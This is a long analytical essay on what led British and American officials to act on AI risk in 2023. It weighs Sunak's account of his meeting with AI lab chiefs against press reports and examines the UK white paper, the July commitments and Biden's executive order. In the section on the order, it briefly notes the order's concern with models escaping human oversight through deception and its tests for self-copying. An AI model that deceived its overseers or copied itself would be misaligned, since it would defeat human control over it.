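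The timing also suggests that using a chatbot was not enough to alarm ministers. By early March, Hunt, Sunak and Donelan had all used ChatGPT, answered a chatbot's questions or talked about ChatGPT, and they were making jokes and talking about growth. The talk of extinction began in late May, after company heads and scientists had raised it. One of them may have tried GPT-4 in the meantime and found it frightening, but none of them said so, and Hunt was still telling a funny story about ChatGPT five weeks after GPT-4's release.

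Others in Parliament openly gave ChatGPT as a reason for their interest in AI. The chair of one inquiry said the committee was looking at large language models "not least because" ChatGPT's arrival had made the public aware of them, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. Skidelsky began his speech in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Lords debate that July, by saying that all the participants knew about ChatGPT. So ministers could have mentioned it without seeming strange. But the committee was only explaining its choice of subject, and a minister trying to justify an international summit on catastrophic risks needed a stronger reason.

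Clifford, Sunak's adviser, mentioned ChatGPT when he explained the summit to MPs afterwards. In evidence published by UK Parliament, he said that very powerful AI systems were already available to the public when Sunak decided to hold the summit, and that many of the MPs would "have used things like ChatGPT". He was giving them a familiar example, and didn't say whether Sunak had used it.

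## What did Sunak later say had moved him, and do other accounts agree?

Rishi Sunak gave his most direct explanation three years after the events, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft's podcast Tools and Weapons that seems to have been recorded in May 2026. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked what had inspired the Bletchley summit, and Sunak said "a particular moment" had led to it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had come to see him in Downing Street. He didn't mention having used a chatbot.

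Sunak said the three men told him that the technology they had worked on for years had begun to surprise them with how quickly it was improving, and that it brought new risks political leaders would have to deal with during their time in office. He said he thought about this overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a meeting of world leaders devoted to AI. He also wanted the companies there because they were developing the technology, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons.

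Sunak gave no date, but he must have meant 24 May 2023. He had only one meeting with Anthropic as prime minister apart from large events, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), and it took place on that day. (ACOBA was the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted the jobs that former ministers took.)

Much of Sunak's account fits the other evidence. LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* says the meeting was on a Wednesday evening, so he could well have slept on it and spoken to his staff in the morning. He remembered wanting to hold the summit within six months, and it opened a little over five months later.

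Sunak got one detail wrong. He thought the three men had appeared together only once before, at a congressional hearing, though he added that this was "from memory". Of the three, only Altman testified at the hearing on 16 May. Amodei had joined Altman at the White House on 4 May, but Google sent its chief executive, not Hassabis. Sunak may have merged the two American events. The mistake is minor, but it shows that he was recalling the spring of 2023 without having checked.

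### Who raised the danger?

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the same meeting differently. Sunak and his officials met the chief executives and some of their advisers in the Cabinet Room, where they politely discussed what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. TIME relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, who could have been from either group or could have heard about it afterwards.

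The UK government's joint statement from that day doesn't settle the question. It attributes some topics to Sunak, such as his approach to regulation, and some promises to the chief executives, but it says they all discussed the risks, up to "existential threats". LBC put that phrase in a headline with Sunak's name, although it comes from the statement and there's no record of who used it at the meeting.

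Other evidence favours TIME's version. Sunak had just been at the G7 summit in Japan, where he said that new AI services needed regulatory "guardrails", according to UKTN (2023). His government had also set up an AI taskforce a month before the meeting, so his visitors are unlikely to have introduced him to the idea that AI carried risks.

TIME also reported that Sunak persuaded each of them to give his government access to their latest models before release, so that the taskforce could test the models for dangers. He would be unlikely to have had that request ready if he had only just learned of the dangers. The joint statement doesn't include this promise, only an agreement to work closely with the taskforce, so the two sides may have settled it over the next few weeks.

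The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Sunak could have raised the risks, and the chief executives could have replied with the warnings he remembered. Three years later, he might remember a striking answer more clearly than the question he had asked. If so, he was wrong only about why the chief executives had come.

Each version also makes someone look good. In TIME's, Sunak asks powerful businessmen hard questions, which would suit people who had worked for him. In Sunak's, the businessmen are candid and responsible, and he was advising Anthropic and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, by the time he told it. But if he had been changing the story to improve his image, he would probably have given the better role to himself rather than to his visitors.

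### The statement that wasn't yet public

According to TIME's sources, Sunak wanted to know why the chief executives had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. The declaration was almost certainly the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which all three signed, but the center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The March letter calling for a pause is a poor match because it isn't known for that comparison.

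Sunak could have known about the statement before it was published. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, so the organizers must have sent the text around beforehand, and somebody could have shown it to Downing Street. If so, he came to the meeting with its warning in mind and wanted the signatories to explain it. The statement, rather than a chatbot or the meeting, would then be the earliest known source of his worry about extinction.

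Or TIME's sources may have mixed up the meeting with the weeks after it. TIME's description of the declaration is closer to Sunak's loose paraphrase in early June, which put AI's risks on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics, than to the original. Someone who had heard him talk about it repeatedly in June could easily have misremembered the question as being from May.

This seems at least as likely as an early copy. If so, TIME's sources were wrong about the document but may still have been right about the subject, since the joint statement shows that existential threats came up on 24 May.

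### When did Sunak decide on a summit?

The accounts conflict more seriously over the summit. According to TIME, Sunak invited the three men to it at the meeting, and Britain "was planning to host" it that November. If so, he can't have had the idea overnight.

The joint statement offers some support for both accounts. Sunak said that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion about AI safety, so he already had the ambition before he went away to reflect. But the statement doesn't mention a summit, and it says this work would build on Britain's part in existing international forums, which suggests the government hadn't yet decided to create a new one. TIME may have been describing the plan with hindsight, or Sunak may have said something vague about getting everyone together and only later turned it into a plan.

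Sunak announced the summit in June. By his account, some people in government were nervous about organizing a global meeting on a new subject so quickly. He compared their reaction to the sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which officials call a decision "brave" to talk a politician out of it. He then asked other leaders for support, including President Biden in Washington. ACOBA also called him the summit's "driving force". This is good evidence that he pushed for the summit himself, but ACOBA was judging whether he could take a job and didn't examine his reasons.

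The deal on access to models also suggests that Downing Street was in a hurry. TIME reported that when Sunak announced "early or priority access" in his June speech, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that meant. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The companies refused because the weights are their most valuable property. Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted by typing questions to the models, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake. People who had long been planning such tests would probably have worked out what access they needed before the prime minister announced a deal.

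Other events besides the meeting could have hurried them. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) said policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit. It mentioned the extinction statement and said lawmakers were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots such as ChatGPT. The extinction statement came out between the meeting and the announcement, so Sunak might have credited the meeting with some of the alarm that followed the statement.

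He also had political reasons to want a success. His party had done very badly in local elections on 4 May, less than three weeks before the meeting. Atlantic Books' page for *Sunak at 10*, a biography by Anthony Seldon and Tom Egerton, calls those elections "crushing" and describes a premiership of unrelenting turbulence. A summit would let him appear as an international leader despite his troubles at home. Neither Sunak nor TIME's sources gave this as a reason, though he would be unlikely to volunteer it, and it doesn't explain why he chose AI.

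### Where ChatGPT comes into Sunak's account

ChatGPT does come up near the end of the podcast, when Sunak and Smith are talking about jobs. Sunak pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the internet took seven years. He used the same figures in a 2026 interview with The House, a magazine about Parliament. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that such rapid change could destroy jobs before new ones appear. This argument doesn't depend on having used ChatGPT. It is also about employment, which he didn't mention when he described the warnings he heard in the Cabinet Room.

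Elliott found that Sunak had become an enthusiastic user of AI. While recovering from a skiing accident, he was building a tool to summarise 20 episodes of his favourite podcasts, along with what people had said about them on social media, in three or four pages. He had learned how from free online courses. He is quite willing to talk about using AI, which makes it a little more significant that he doesn't describe using it in 2023. But people often talk more about a new hobby than about something they tried once, three years ago.

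A chatbot could still have affected Sunak through his visitors. They told him their technology had surprised them, and by May 2023 that technology included GPT-4. But they may have been thinking mainly of internal results, and Sunak didn't name any system they had mentioned.

ChatGPT probably also helped the three men get a meeting with Sunak, without supplying the content of their warning. TIME introduced the meeting as following ChatGPT's "blockbuster release", and it's hard to imagine a prime minister receiving those three men together a year earlier. Sunak did say, though, that AI had already been on his mind because he had spent time in California, and he told ACOBA that he met leading figures in AI and technology regularly.

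### Sunak's jobs and later views

Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. He told ACOBA that the company had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his fees to a charity he and his wife had set up. The committee found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the job. It barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic for two years after he left office. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) covers a second paid post, at Microsoft, which he announced that October.

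Giving the fees away reduces his financial interest, but he still had reason to speak well of both companies. He acknowledged this in the podcast while defending how Anthropic had handled Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company limited its release. He said he was an adviser, so "I would say this, wouldn't I?" He didn't give a similar warning when he told the story about Amodei and the others in the Cabinet Room.

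The jobs may have affected his memory in a subtler way. In March 2026, he told a room of chief executives that working with "the two technology companies" had left him "even more convinced" of how much AI would change and how quickly, according to Fortune (2026). The speed of progress was also the first of the two messages he remembered from 2023. After recently spending months hearing about it from the same companies, he may remember it as a bigger part of the 2023 conversation than it was.

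In November 2025, Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were already volunteering their models for tests. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) wrote that his view of AI's risks had "softened considerably" since the summit. This may overstate the change, because he hadn't wanted new laws in 2023 either. He told Smith that he had deliberately combined safety tests with a refusal to pass any new rules for AI.

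By the time he spoke to Smith, he thought that governments could no longer handle powerful models case by case and needed an agreed set of guidelines. In September 2026, he went further and backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. He wrote that voluntary testing "was right for 2023" but "isn't enough now", as reported in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026). He also recalled that when he put "loss of control" on the summit's agenda, he worried that it "sounded like science fiction". That worry helps explain why he relied so heavily on experts in his speeches, though he didn't say whether he had doubted the danger himself.

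Sunak's reason for listening to AI labs has changed much less than his policies. "When the labs themselves are asking for speed limits, governments should listen," he wrote in 2026. He gave much the same reason in his October 2023 speech, before Anthropic or Microsoft employed him. That makes his account of the meeting more believable, because someone who thinks this way could well have changed his plans after three developers told him they were worried.

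In his interview with Elliott, Sunak said he wished he had done more on AI and had spoken to the country more about the coming changes. He thought AI should be one of the three or so personal priorities that a prime minister drives through the whole government. He regretted not doing more to prepare families and public services for the change and to reassure people who were anxious. He expressed no similar regret about human extinction, the fear most closely associated with his summit, so he may not think he neglected it.

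### The advisers and effective altruism

Laurie Clarke gave a different explanation in Politico in September 2023, before the summit, arguing that people sympathetic to effective altruism had helped push existential risk up the government's agenda. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see preventing an AI catastrophe as one of the best ways to do it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later cited Clarke's article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, in arguing that such distant dangers had often overshadowed the harm companies were already doing with AI.

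Clarke said the March 2023 white paper had dealt with existential risks in just four words, "high impact, low probability". In April, the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times about the race to build "God-like AI". He warned that such AI could make the human race obsolete or destroy it, and urged developers and governments to slow down. Clarke wrote that his essay and the two open letters helped create the media frenzy that prompted Sunak to say he was "looking very carefully" at the risk.

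Hogarth then became chair of the government's taskforce. He had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies, so he knew people in the industry as well as people who feared what it was building. Clarke reported that the government first intended the taskforce to build Britain's own AI capability, and that safety became more important once Hogarth arrived. The change had probably begun before then, since the joint statement of 24 May already said that the taskforce would work on approaches to AI safety.

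Matt Clifford advised the taskforce and represented Sunak in preparing the summit. At an effective altruism conference in London that June, he encouraged people who cared about AI safety to work in government, because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He said most people in policy didn't know arguments about risk that would be familiar to his audience. He also warned that hyping apocalyptic risks didn't usually persuade policymakers. If he was right, these arguments hadn't spread far through the government by June, when Sunak announced the summit, though a few people close to the prime minister clearly knew them well.

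Clarke also described how specialists' ideas reached Downing Street. In July, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, worked on a paper about regulating frontier AI with the research group Centre for the Governance of AI and people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper's ideas included requiring licences for the most powerful models. The think tank presented it at Number 10 with Sunak's special advisers on AI present. Sunak mentioned licences for large training runs to MPs on 4 July. Clarke didn't date the presentation, so Sunak may have spoken before it, but he could have picked up his technical vocabulary in a similar way.

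A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced the government's AI policy, and said that Clifford wasn't part of the movement's core. Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the groups Clarke named, denied that the movement was advancing the AI companies' interests. It said that people inspired by effective altruism had been warning about AI since before the current companies existed, and that many of the groups it funded wanted strong regulation despite the industry's objections.

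Some of Clarke's evidence concerns events after the Downing Street meeting: Hogarth's appointment, Clifford's speech, the July paper and the taskforce's new partnerships, which she reported in September and which included one with the Center for AI Safety. These events help explain why the summit concentrated on frontier AI, but not why Sunak had become interested in the risks by 24 May. Her best evidence for that is Hogarth's essay, the groups' earlier lobbying and Sunak's contact with the companies.

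Clarke's account and Sunak's overlap on the companies. She reported that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Anthropic had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from people and organizations in the effective altruism movement. The movement's ideas also had followers on DeepMind's safety teams. If the three chief executives who visited Sunak had partly learned to think about catastrophe from effective altruists, he could have heard the movement's arguments from them and remembered those arguments as the executives' own. The three men might also have worried about their technology without the movement's influence.

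Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who considers himself an effective altruist, told Clarke that groups like his had petitioned the government for years about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. He said the government had become more receptive, but he wasn't sure that the groups had "gotten any better at it" and just thought "the world's gotten worse".

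Belfield was right that the lobbying wasn't new, though he had a reason to play it down, since critics were accusing groups like his of having too much influence. *Future Proof*, a report the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in June 2021, explained how relatively small changes could make Britain much more resilient to AI and engineered pandemics, according to Prospect. Toby Ord, an influential Oxford researcher on existential risk, co-wrote it. The government had therefore had these arguments for nearly two years when Sunak met the chief executives, so lobbying alone can't explain why he acted in 2023. ChatGPT's popularity and the companies' public warnings were much newer. The lobbyists' earlier work probably mattered more once Sunak wanted to act, because they already had proposals for him and people who could work on them.

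## Which systems and which dangers did the official documents name?

In 2023, officials talking about AI told stories about chatbots, fake voices and a film villain, but their governments left those stories out of their written policies.

The stories may still have been important. Government documents pass through many departments, whose staff have little reason to explain how a leader felt or to tie a policy to one company's product. Biden could have been badly frightened by a chatbot and still signed an order that never mentioned one. The documents are better evidence of which dangers each government was prepared to act on, and of whether its plans changed after ChatGPT came out.

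Three documents contain much of the policy. The British white paper came out in March. The White House fact sheet *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* covers the July commitments, which are also summarized by the law firm WilmerHale in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) and by the standards body ANSI (2023). The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the text of Biden's order.

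| Document | Main dangers | Reason for acting now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 29 March 2023 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, fake pornography, dangerous advice, disinformation, cyberattacks | Other countries were writing rules, and Britain wanted to attract AI companies | UK government |
| Voluntary commitments, 21 July 2023 | Misuse in biology and hacking, bias, loss of privacy, AI-made recordings and images that people can't identify | To seize AI's "tremendous promise" and manage its risks | White House, WilmerHale, ANSI |
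| Executive order, 30 October 2023 | Fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, biological and other weapons | "The rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" | Federal Register |

### ChatGPT in the white paper's footnotes

The white paper named ChatGPT only in four footnotes, in the titles of cited articles, and didn't name GPT-4 at all. It said a good deal about large language models and called them "an indication of the transformative developments yet to come". It said these models had developed "beyond expectations" over the previous four years, a period that began long before ChatGPT's release.

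Two of the footnotes support the officials' warning that large language models let hackers with little technical skill run phishing campaigns, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. In one of the articles the officials cited, a security company reported that criminals were starting to use ChatGPT. No minister is known to have linked ChatGPT so directly to a danger that spring. The officials may have only read about the problem, though, without trying the chatbot themselves.

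The other two footnotes are about accuracy. The UK government warned that language models "are not trained on a sense of truth" and can produce falsehoods that seem highly credible. Jeremy Hunt encountered such an error a few weeks later, when ChatGPT wrongly identified Sunak as the current chancellor.

"A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" had connected ChatGPT to crime and to convincing mistakes by March, but it still called specific regulatory action on large language models "premature" because such action could stifle innovation and discourage people from using AI. The government promised instead to make these models a core focus of its monitoring.

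Michelle Donelan used chatbots as an example in arguing for light regulation. In her foreword, she pointed out that asking a chatbot to summarize a long article carries very different risks from asking it for medical advice, and concluded that the government should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Two months later, Richard Blumenthal also worried about chatbots giving bad medical advice, but he used the example to suggest that independent laboratories should test the models.

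### How much of the plan was older than ChatGPT?

Most of the white paper's approach dates from before ChatGPT. The government published its proposals in July 2022 and took comments until 26 September, nine weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than 130 people and organizations replied, and officials met 39 of them.

The July proposals already included a plan for existing regulators to each apply a set of broad principles in their own field, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In the white paper, officials merged safety with security, which reduced the principles from six to five. The main addition was a group of central functions, such as monitoring risks across the whole economy, which officials said they had added in response to the comments.

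Taylor Wessing noted that the white paper appeared "after some delay", so officials had four months to rethink it in light of ChatGPT. They added references to the chatbot but kept the plan. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT hadn't alarmed the people responsible for British AI policy by March, though a policy that has already been through public consultation is hard to change quickly.

The absence of GPT-4 is much weaker evidence. Officials were still editing in the second half of March, since they mention the Budget, which Hunt delivered on 15 March, the day after GPT-4's release. They could have added a reference to the new model in that time, but not developed a new policy. The government's web page also carries a later date, 3 August 2023, but the correction it lists affects only some of the consultation questions, so the date doesn't mean officials rewrote the policy after the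 extinction statement.

The white paper's reasons for acting quickly are mostly economic. Officials wrote that there was "no time to waste" if Britain was to strengthen its position as one of the best places to start an AI company. Businesses had also told them that Britain's patchwork of rules was confusing. The UK government made the same complaint in a press release on the proposals, saying that the patchwork could hold organizations back from using AI to its full potential.

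### "High impact but low probability"

In Politico, Clarke quoted four words from the white paper almost accurately. The UK government said in the paper that a central team would monitor "'high impact but low probability' risks", and gave as examples existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI's risks to biosecurity. The word "existential" appears nowhere else in the white paper.

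Clarke's description makes the passage sound more dismissive than it was. Calling a danger unlikely but very serious is an ordinary way to describe something a government should prepare for. Sunak still called loss of control unlikely in his October speech, so the government's public estimate of the probability doesn't seem to have changed much since March, though the prime minister was spending more time on the subject.

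Other parts of the white paper also show the influence of people who worried about advanced AI. The paper mentions research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and cites the AI companies Anthropic and Conjecture on ways to make AI safer. It suggests that the government could track the computing power companies use to train large language models, and perhaps require companies by law to report models above a certain size. The footnote to this passage cites a 2022 submission by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that later presented a paper on frontier AI at Number 10.

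Ministers had access to these ideas before any of them spoke publicly about extinction. But the ideas were easy to overlook in a long document whose main message was that Britain welcomed AI businesses.

The white paper also supports Clarke's account of the taskforce. In March, the taskforce's stated purpose was to build British capability in foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and make sure the country benefited from them. The UK government didn't describe it as a body for testing whether the models were dangerous.

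### What did the July commitments cover?

The White House fact sheet on the July commitments opens by claiming that Biden, Harris and their administration had "moved with urgency" on AI "since taking office", which would mean since January 2021. Prabhakar and Buchanan both remembered interest in AI growing later. Their accounts are more believable, because a White House announcing a success has no reason to admit that it started late. Someone who read only the fact sheet wouldn't know that there had been a turn in 2023.

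According to WilmerHale, the fact sheet named biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of "the most significant sources of AI risks" and also mentioned AI's wider effects on society. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. ANSI reported that they also promised to prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and to work on ways for people to tell whether AI had made a recording or an image.

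The concern about biosecurity is hard to trace to anything Biden is known to have seen. The Springsteen song, the picture of his dog and the fake recordings had nothing to do with biosecurity, and Harris didn't mention it in her statement after the May meeting with the chief executives.

The companies may have suggested one of the main dangers on the list. They had to agree to the commitments, and WilmerHale noted that many AI companies were already red-teaming their models. Staff who specialized in national security could also have asked for it to be included. Either way, the suggestion would have come from people with technical knowledge.

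### Fake voices and the executive order

The order that Biden signed in October directed more than 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024) in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. No single experience, such as using a chatbot, watching a film or hearing a cloned voice, could account for all of those actions.

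The order's opening list of harms starts with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, followed by harms to workers, competition and national security. Fraud would include the phone scams that worried Biden, in which criminals imitate people's relatives. The fake images and voice cloning that Bruce Reed said Biden had come across fit the part of the order about "synthetic content", meaning text, images and recordings that software has made or heavily altered. Biden gave the commerce secretary 240 days to report on ways to label and detect such material, and officials would then write guidance based on the report.

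The order is harder to explain as the work of a president alarmed by human extinction. Biden didn't mention extinction in the first four sections, which contain the order's reasons, principles, definitions and security measures. He also devoted much of the order to discrimination, consumer protection and workers' rights, which would be strange for someone preoccupied with the end of humanity. But many of these subjects have no obvious connection to fake voices either. Several continue the administration's earlier work, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden cited.

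The strictest rules in those sections have a different focus. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register text defines these as large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and gives three examples of the threat:

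- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of computer systems
- escaping human control or oversight through deception

The companies had to tell the government how they protected these models from theft and what their red-team tests had found. Until the government issued its own testing standards, these reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. The last example on the list and the tests for self-copying concern dangers similar to those behind the extinction statement, although the order treats them as matters of national security.

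By comparison, the section on synthetic content mostly called for officials to study the problem and write guidance. Biden's alarm at a fake of himself may help explain why labelling got its own section, but it does little to explain why his government placed its toughest demands on developers of very powerful models.

Buchanan's early interest in computing power explains that part better. Until the commerce secretary set a permanent definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, a measure of computing power. The British white paper had suggested a similar measure in March, so specialists in both countries already knew the idea.

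The first four sections of Biden's executive order don't name ChatGPT or GPT-4, and they mention large language models only once, as a helpful tool. Biden told the defence and homeland security departments to try using AI, "such as large-language models", to find and fix flaws in government software. This task is similar to the competition that Buchanan remembered pushing for earlier that year.

The order's stated reason for urgency was the speed of AI's progress. This doesn't favour any one explanation, because an official could have got the impression of rapid progress from ChatGPT, a graph of scaling laws or a chief executive. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack.

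### The papers for Bletchley

The British government also published research on frontier AI in October, including a discussion paper on its capabilities and risks. In its later response to the white paper consultation, it said that this research "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. Sunak had announced the summit in June, so these papers can't explain his decision to hold it, but they may well have influenced what he said and what the governments discussed there.

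Besides a joint declaration, the governments at Bletchley agreed to the testing of AI models, a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain, and an international panel on frontier AI risk modelled on the one for climate change, according to *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023). Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. These measures are meant to find out how dangerous the models are, and governments could agree to them without first agreeing on whether AI might cause human extinction.

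Gill also quoted a British government statement from 26 October that described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI, which would deny people its benefits. The white paper had made much the same argument in March, that people would be reluctant to use AI if they didn't trust it.

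## How far can officials' own explanations be trusted?

An official can be honest about what changed his mind and still be wrong. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people making ordinary choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people mostly work out what would plausibly have influenced them, but feel as if they are remembering it.

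### The stockings and the novel

In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

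The shoppers overlooked something that had affected them. An official who wrongly credits a chatbot makes the opposite mistake, which Nisbett and Wilson also studied. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's impact on readers, yet 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it guessed it would have had the same effect on them.

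That last result matters for 2023. It is obviously plausible that a president would worry more about machines after watching one write a song. Biden, his aides and a reporter could all have arrived at that story separately, whether or not it was true, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to look for large causes when explaining large effects. Someone explaining a shift in government priorities may therefore choose a dramatic moment over a mundane cause, such as a new chief of staff rearranging the schedule. Nisbett and Wilson thought explanations would become more stereotyped with time, as people forgot what had been in front of them. Sunak gave his account three years late, which counts against it. But he credited a meeting rather than ChatGPT, the stock explanation of 2023, so he doesn't seem to have simply borrowed the usual story.

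### Were the shoppers wrong?

The main objection to generalizing from the stockings is that the shoppers may have answered correctly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credited this argument to a 1978 paper by Smith and Miller. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper compared each pair with the previous one and preferred the new pair if it was no worse. Because the stockings were identical, she would always choose the pair on the far right. She would be choosing by quality, and position would only determine the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compared her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person.

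*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the same experiment, makes a related complaint, that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson themselves admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. So the experiment can't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life, let alone in government.

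This objection defends the officials' honesty more than it helps explain the 2023 turn. Sunak may be right that he wanted a summit because of warnings from three chief executives. But ChatGPT's success may have been why those three men were in the Cabinet Room, just as the order of the stockings was why the shopper saw one pair last. A historian wants to know about both causes, and Sunak can report the first much more reliably than the second.

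### Reasons to believe the officials

More recent experiments suggest that people understand their own choices better than earlier research indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much each feature had actually mattered, and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

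The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who heard about the homes experiment had predicted only 0.44. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their own reasons than an attentive outsider does.

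But a participant who had just made 100 similar choices, and had known to pay attention to how she made them, was far better placed to explain herself than a president is. Biden didn't choose between two listed options, and nobody can estimate what mattered to him from a single gradual change of priorities. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who thought themselves insightful weren't reliably more accurate. So an official's confidence in his explanation is a poor guide to whether it's right.

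Even Nisbett and Wilson thought people would often be right about a cause that was striking and plausible, if there were few other plausible candidates. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. Biden's surprise at a fake recording of himself fits this description well, at least as an explanation of why voice cloning bothered him. The Springsteen song was striking and plausible too, but in the spring of 2023 many other things could have made a president think about AI.

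Leaders do respond to direct experience. A president may read about phone scams in several briefings and take them seriously only once he hears a machine imitate his voice. Biden's aides presumably believed something like this, since they prepared a demonstration when they could have sent him another memo. They knew him well, so their choice is some evidence that demonstrations worked on him.

Diamond's and Reed's accounts also came within months of the demonstration, when the memories of those involved were still fresh. Prabhakar spoke to Levy much later, but she had attended the demonstration.

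### Why would an aide tell this story?

An aide has good reasons to tell a reporter about a demonstration even if it changed nothing. One is that it is vivid. Readers are more likely to remember a song about New Jersey and Delaware than the fact that senior officials were holding two or three meetings a week. In an essay on AI governance, Boine argued that stories are central drivers of AI law and policy, citing as one example the launch of Sputnik, which Americans describe as the start of their own journey to space. The Oval Office session gives the story of the administration's AI policy a similar beginning.

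The story also makes Biden look curious and involved. He was 80 that spring and running for re-election, so his staff had a particular reason to like an account of him enjoying new technology.

This kind of explanation also leaves people out. If a chatbot convinced the president, reporters have less reason to ask which executives he met, who had been lobbying his staff, or how long officials had been working on the subject. The omission needn't be deliberate, because an aide with five minutes to explain a policy will naturally begin with the interesting part. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argued that ChatGPT's launch helped to concentrate more power in the largest technology companies. If they are right, an account that doesn't mention those companies is missing something important. Sunak's account does include them, and centres on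 their chief executives, but it leaves out his own advisers.

Aides who had a motive to tell a story would probably have told it even if it were false. That makes their account weaker evidence, but it may still be true.

### How sudden events help people who are already prepared

Political scientists who study how subjects reach the top of a government's agenda usually expect to find both an event like the demonstration and preparation like the earlier staff work, rather than only one. John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on the American government is the starting point for much of this research, described three "streams" that run largely separately: problems that people want solved; policies, which specialists draft and revise for years whether or not anyone important is interested; and politics, which includes elections, changes of staff and the public mood. A subject rises on the agenda when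 the three come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who have a proposal ready can then attach it to a current problem.

Thomas Birkland studied the sudden events that can open such a window, mostly disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes. He defines a focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or is a sign that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. This timing helps outsiders because officials cannot deal with the matter quietly first.

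ChatGPT is an unusual focusing event because it was a product launch and had hurt hardly anyone when it came out. In other ways it fits the term very well. It was sudden, and a British chancellor, a California congressman and a schoolchild could all try it in the same month. It also differs from an oil spill, where the problem is obvious, because people mostly had to decide for themselves what problem ChatGPT posed. People in each capital attached the dangers they already had in mind, which would help explain why the American and British governments listed different dangers that May.

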